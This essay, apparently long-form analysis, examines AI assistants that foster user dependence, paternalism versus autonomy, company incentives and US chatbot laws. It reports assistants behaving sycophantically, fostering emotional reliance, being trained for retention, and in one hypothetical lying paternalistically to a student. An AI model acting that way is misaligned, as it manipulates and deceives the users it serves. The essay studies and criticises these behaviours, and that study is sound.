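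Christman's test also has trouble with deeply ingrained habits, because a person might not have resisted them even while watching them form. The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a wife who contentedly defers to her husband in everything. Philosophers still disagree about whether she is autonomous, and they would presumably disagree about a user who happily let an assistant run his marriage. Andrea Westlund argues that people can be committed to deferring and still be autonomous if they are answerable to others for it. The man could try explaining to his brother why he asks the assistant every night. If he couldn't defend the habit to someone who knows him, that would be better evidence about his autonomy than anything he told the assistant.

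### Deciding for someone else

A teacher who insists that students learn algebra is accountable to a school and to parents. A developer that trained its assistant to insist on algebra would be deciding what millions of strangers ought to learn, often based on a few lines of text. Even when the developer was right, it would be treating adults as pupils. John Stuart Mill thought a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

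The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one thinks it will do them good. Refusing to tell the man whether his partner loves him barely fits this definition, since the assistant doesn't know. Telling the student it can't solve her equation, so that she will try it herself, fits much better because the assistant is lying to her for her own good.

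Paternalism is easier to justify when it serves the person's own goals. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* separates cases where people are mistaken by the standards of their own ideal selves (internal) from cases where they are mistaken only by someone else's (external). If the student has said she wants to pass, warning her that copying won't help appeals to her own goal. Giving the accountant programming lessons imposes someone else's goal. If an assistant may interfere only in ways the person would endorse on reflection, only internal paternalism is allowed, but the assistant still has to guess what the person's ideal self would want.

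Mill gave the example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, others may stop him to find out whether he knows the danger. If he does know, those who accept only this "soft" paternalism would let him cross. An assistant could follow the same rule by pointing out a user's habit of relying on it once and then respecting the user's decision.

Rigid rules can also backfire in training. Anthropic worries that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to. A fixed reward for referring people to friends would carry a similar risk.

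### Letting users choose

Anderson and colleagues would leave much of this to users, who could opt in to a well-being mode and choose a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. A plain description would tell them when each one will challenge them. The accountant could keep the concierge, and the student might choose the coach until Thursday. The researchers answer four objections:

| Objection | Reply |
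|---|---|
| Training on people's preferences is the best default, because an assistant that puts well-being first could be intrusive or moralising | The default can stay, with the new mode as an option |
| Long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure | Follow-up can be voluntary and minimal |
| The mode would impose contested values | Users choose the role, see the reasons for any challenge and can overrule it |
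| Better product design would be enough without new training | A model trained for approval would keep working against the design |

They concede the third objection in part, since defaults and labels still steer people. Calling an option "coach", for example, implies that choosing it is admirable. The evidence on the fourth objection is mixed. Added instructions prevented most of the harm in the Turkish maths trial, but the small tutor that relied on instructions usually gave the answer when simulated students kept demanding it.

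The first reply creates the biggest difficulty, because the people who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one. Half the students who could switch off a tutor's guardrails did so. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users depend on it. If the coach is optional, perhaps 180 of the other 900 would choose the coach, but only 5 of the 100 dependent users would.

### Defaults and promises

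A developer could instead turn the coach on by default and let people switch it off. Perhaps 40 of the 100 dependent users would keep it, eight times as many as before. But 600 of the others might keep it too, including people like the blind woman who never wanted coaching.

Defaults are powerful because people tend to leave things as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism notes that more employees save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically. It also cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned why someone had chosen it, so developers needn't hide what they are doing. But an employee can forget about a pension for years, whereas the man would see the coach every night and could soon turn it off.

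He might do better with a commitment made in advance. In a scheme called Save More Tomorrow, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, which is easier than giving up money they already have. The man could similarly tell the assistant at noon not to judge his partner's feelings after ten at night for the next month. It would still talk to him and help with everything else.

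This would suit people who know they have a problem but can't stop themselves in the moment, such as the posters with OCD who asked others how to stop. It wouldn't help someone who saw no problem. Anderson and colleagues propose that an assistant name such a pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. The assistant should probably ask the man the next day, because he is likely to refuse at midnight.

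A commitment also needs limits, because the man may sincerely withdraw his consent at midnight, and a promise he could never revoke would give his past self too much power over him. But if he could cancel it immediately, it would fail on the nights he made it for. A reasonable compromise is to let him cancel at any time but have the cancellation take effect the next morning. He could still open another assistant that night, so the commitment would only slow him down. And if his partner had just threatened him, the assistant should discuss it immediately, whatever he had asked for at noon.

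## Would a company train and keep such an assistant?

For a user to commit at noon to going without the assistant's answer at midnight, a company has to offer that option and keep offering it even while its rivals simply answer the user.

### What companies say they want

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company isn't trying to hold people's attention, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that they find it useful. Both measures suit the accountant, who gets her script in a few minutes and comes back when she needs another. But a student who copies her algebra answers in five minutes every evening would also do well on both.

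OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time is beneficial, and the man would probably say that his time is. In October 2025 OpenAI also made it explicit in the Spec that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour.

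Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such friends because they get something valuable from them, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic counts encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of real care. It also says Claude is central to its commercial success. In February 2026 it announced that it would keep adverts out of Claude, arguing that they would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude.

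Meta has been more open to AI companionship. In a 2025 interview, Mark Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more. He suggested that AI could meet some of that demand, though he doubted it would replace in-person friendships. That July, Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to follow up on earlier conversations, and that contractors' documents listed user retention as one of the aims. An assistant that asked the man whether he had talked to his brother would also be following up, but whether this helped him would depend on whether the company rewarded the assistant for getting him to talk to his brother or for bringing him back to the app.

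### What they have built

Since August 2025 ChatGPT has interrupted long sessions with a message asking whether it is a good time for a break. The user can click to keep chatting or to say that the conversation was helpful. The man might never see this message, because he gets his answer and leaves within fifteen minutes. A timer for a single session can't detect his reliance, which would show up in the number of nights he asks.

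OpenAI announced another change that suits him better. If someone asks whether to break up with a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through instead of giving an answer. This addresses his reliance on the assistant for decisions, but he could still ask it every night whether his partner loves him.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released modes for students that guide them with questions. OpenAI built its study mode by giving the model written instructions instead of new training, and students could switch it off at any point in a conversation. OpenAI said it hoped to train the behaviour into its main models later. Like the optional coach, these modes may not reach the students who most need them.

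OpenAI has gone further with defaults for teenagers. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, according to Gizmodo. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI says teenagers get this version automatically, with features including Quiet Hours, Study Hours and break reminders.

### What they have tested

OpenAI also tests how its models respond to emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal reports that the company defines this as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people.

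OpenAI had just updated its main model, GPT-5, to encourage such users to seek contact with other people. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. The company made emotional reliance a standard test for later models and began reporting the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with each release. In December 2025 the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 scored 0.955 out of 1, up from 0.785 for GPT-5.1. The faster version's score fell from 0.945 to 0.938.

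Like the benchmarks from outside the companies, these tests score what a model says, not what users do afterwards.

In late 2025, Anthropic published results for two related problems, sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages and 56% on longer conversations, so testing one reply at a time would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

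In another test, Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic and checked whether they changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic says it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. That may well have been the right decision, since needless objections don't help users, and Opus 4.5 did very well on Anthropic's other tests of sycophancy. But users would have the same complaint much more often about an assistant that coached them.

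There is less evidence about users over time. OpenAI took part in the month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab, and Google ran the one in Sierra Leone. Both trials studied existing assistants, so neither shows what would happen if a company trained an assistant on such results.

Anthropic says its training reward for sensitive conversations combines people's preferences with data that reflect its own ideas about Claude's character. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people like an answer in the moment. Neither company's post mentions rewarding a model for how well people later manage without it. A company could do this without announcing it, but outsiders would have no way to check.

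### How the company gets paid

OpenAI argues that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. Whether this is true depends on how people pay and what they do once they need less help.

Suppose the student uses an assistant for homework 30 times a month, and each session costs the company 20 cents to run. In one case she needs answers for ten months. In the other she learns algebra in four months, and then opens the assistant only five times a month to check her work. With invented prices, the company's profit over the ten months would be:

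| How the company gets paid | She needs answers for ten months | She learns in four months |
|---|---|---|
| $20 a month, and she keeps subscribing | $140 | $170 |
| $20 a month, and she cancels once she has learned | $140 | $56 |
| Adverts worth 30 cents a session | $30 | $15 |
| 50 cents a session | $90 | $45 |
| $100 from her school if she passes an exam without the assistant | −$60 | $70 |

With a flat subscription, as with a gym membership, the company earns the most from customers who pay every month and hardly use the product. If the student learns and stays, the company earns $30 more because she costs less to serve. If she cancels, it loses $84. Across many such students, the company would earn more overall if at least 74% of those who learned kept subscribing.

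Reputation could also make up the loss. If the student cancelled but her better marks persuaded friends to join, and each stayed for four months, the company would need one or two extra subscribers to break even. This works best when other people can see the benefit, as her friends can with her exam mark. Nobody can see that the man has stopped asking about his partner. People also preferred the sycophantic model in experiments, so word of mouth could favour that kind of assistant instead.

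The table assumes that coaching costs no more than giving answers. In the CoMeT experiment, learners sent more than three times as many messages to the tutor that made them decide things for themselves. If coaching tripled the cost of each session for four months, it would add $48. The student's lighter use afterwards would save only $5 a month, so the company would need almost ten months to recover the money.

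Adverts and payment per session both reward more use. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised not to optimise for time spent there. It could keep that promise and still earn more whenever people had more conversations. Businesses often pay for the amount of text a model processes, which also rewards more use. The accountant's employer sees the bill and can move to a cheaper supplier, but the man gets no bill if his assistant is free.

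Payment for results is the only arrangement in the table under which the company loses money if the student never learns. But the contract has to specify the right result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, has charged 99 cents for each question its AI agent resolves. If a customer learned how to fix the problem, they wouldn't ask again, and Intercom would lose the next fee. A school that paid for exam passes would avoid penalizing the company for teaching, but the company could still choose students who were going to pass anyway.

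A company's incentive also depends on how many things people use its assistant for. A student who has learned algebra may next want help with chemistry, so a general assistant can keep her as a customer after she stops needing it for algebra. An app that offers only companionship has much more to lose if its users find other company. Companies therefore have little financial reason to build independence into the products whose users may need it most.

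### An app "designed to be deleted"

Dating apps have long risked losing customers by succeeding, because a couple who meet on one may both stop paying. Hinge nevertheless advertises itself as the app "designed to be deleted". Its revenue grew by 39% in 2024, to about $550 million, so a company can attract customers by promising that they will leave.

Hinge has also collected the kind of evidence an assistant's developer would need. In 2018 it began asking users who had exchanged phone numbers whether they had met, and whether they would want to see that kind of person again. It used the answers to improve its recommendations. The questions cover what happened away from the app, though a good first date is only weak evidence that someone will soon be able to delete it.

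Hinge belongs to Match Group, which also owns Tinder. On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California, alleging that its apps use game-like features to keep people paying and swiping, contrary to Hinge's slogan. Match Group called the lawsuit ridiculous and said it tries to get people on dates and off its apps. The allegations don't prove that Hinge holds back good matches, and many people do meet partners there. But users can't easily check whether it does, because someone still single after a year doesn't know whom the app could have shown them.

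Match Group's site Match.com offered six free months to subscribers who didn't meet "someone special" in their first six. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company failed to explain the offer's conditions properly and made subscriptions hard to cancel. In August 2025, Match Group agreed to pay $14 million to settle the case. A guarantee can give a company a reason to help its customers succeed, but also to write conditions that few of them meet.

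### Chatbot laws

Laws could stop companies from competing for users by making them more dependent. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that twelve American states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by July 2026. California and New York have since added stricter ones for children. These are some of the main laws:

| Law | In force | Reminders | Reports | Limits on engagement |
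|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | Every three hours, that the chatbot is an AI | None | None |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Every three hours for known minors, including to take a break | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Few |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Every three hours for minors, including to take a break | Yearly number of crisis referrals | No simulated emotional dependence with minors |
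| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Every three hours, or every hour for minors | Number of crisis referrals, published online | No manipulative techniques for keeping minors engaged |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | Not its main approach | Not its main approach | Twelve banned features for under-18s, including flattery |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Replaces SB 243's rules for known minors | Risk assessments and independent audits | Time limits for minors, and liability for replies that foster reliance |

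All six laws target "companion" chatbots, but their definitions differ. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), California's and Washington's definitions may include general assistants that can sustain a relationship. Oregon's applies only if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeps up a personal dialogue. The man's assistant may do none of this until he asks about his partner, so Oregon's law might not cover it.

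Reminders that he is talking to an AI would do little for him anyway. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists New York among the states that require them every three hours for all users. He could ask his question every night without ever talking long enough to get one. He also already knows he is talking to an AI, so a reminder wouldn't make him less anxious.

The rules on engagement address the problem much more directly, but they mostly protect children. California's SB 1119 is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the law makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of reply, including excessive praise and emotionally manipulative replies that tend to foster reliance and isolate children from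 friends and family.

An earlier draft shows how hard such rules are to write. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June version that defined "sycophantic" replies as those that validate a user with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. A court applying this to a single reply would need to know why the company trained the model that way or how users reacted. The draft also limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. These limits might cut off a student whom the assistant was coaching, but would leave plenty of time to copy answers.

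New York's new law instead bans chatbots from using flattery with under-18s, encouraging secrecy or suggesting that they have a real relationship with the child, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Gluck told both reporters that the wording leaves it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. A company might worry that praising a student for a correct step counts as flattery, although such feedback is part of good teaching.

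Fines and lawsuits can change the calculation for a company. New York's fines can reach $25,000 per violation, about what the company in the earlier example would earn from 180 students who needed answers for ten months. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

Companies may welcome some rules, because they lose fewer customers to a limit that also binds their rivals. OpenAI supported SB 1119, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had said they opposed the June version unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive.

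Some rules outside the United States also cover adults. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed rules for humanlike chatbots that would forbid companies to make dependence a design goal. Companies would also have to assess how dependent users were and step in when someone showed signs of addiction. That would address the man's problem more directly than a timer, but it would require the company to monitor his emotions.

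California, Oregon and Washington require companies to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. These reports reveal little about how users fare, including whether anyone called the service. If the number doubled, more users might be in distress, or the company might have become better at noticing distress.

SB 1119 comes closer to requiring evidence of outcomes. According to CalMatters (2026), a company will have to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and summarise the results of any evaluation of each kind of harm. It could apparently do this with simulated conversations, without following real children or testing how they manage when the chatbot is off. The state's attorney general can request an auditor's report if there is good reason, but has to keep it confidential. Parents therefore couldn't use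 the reports to choose between assistants, and a company whose assistant did well would have to publish the results itself for them to attract customers.
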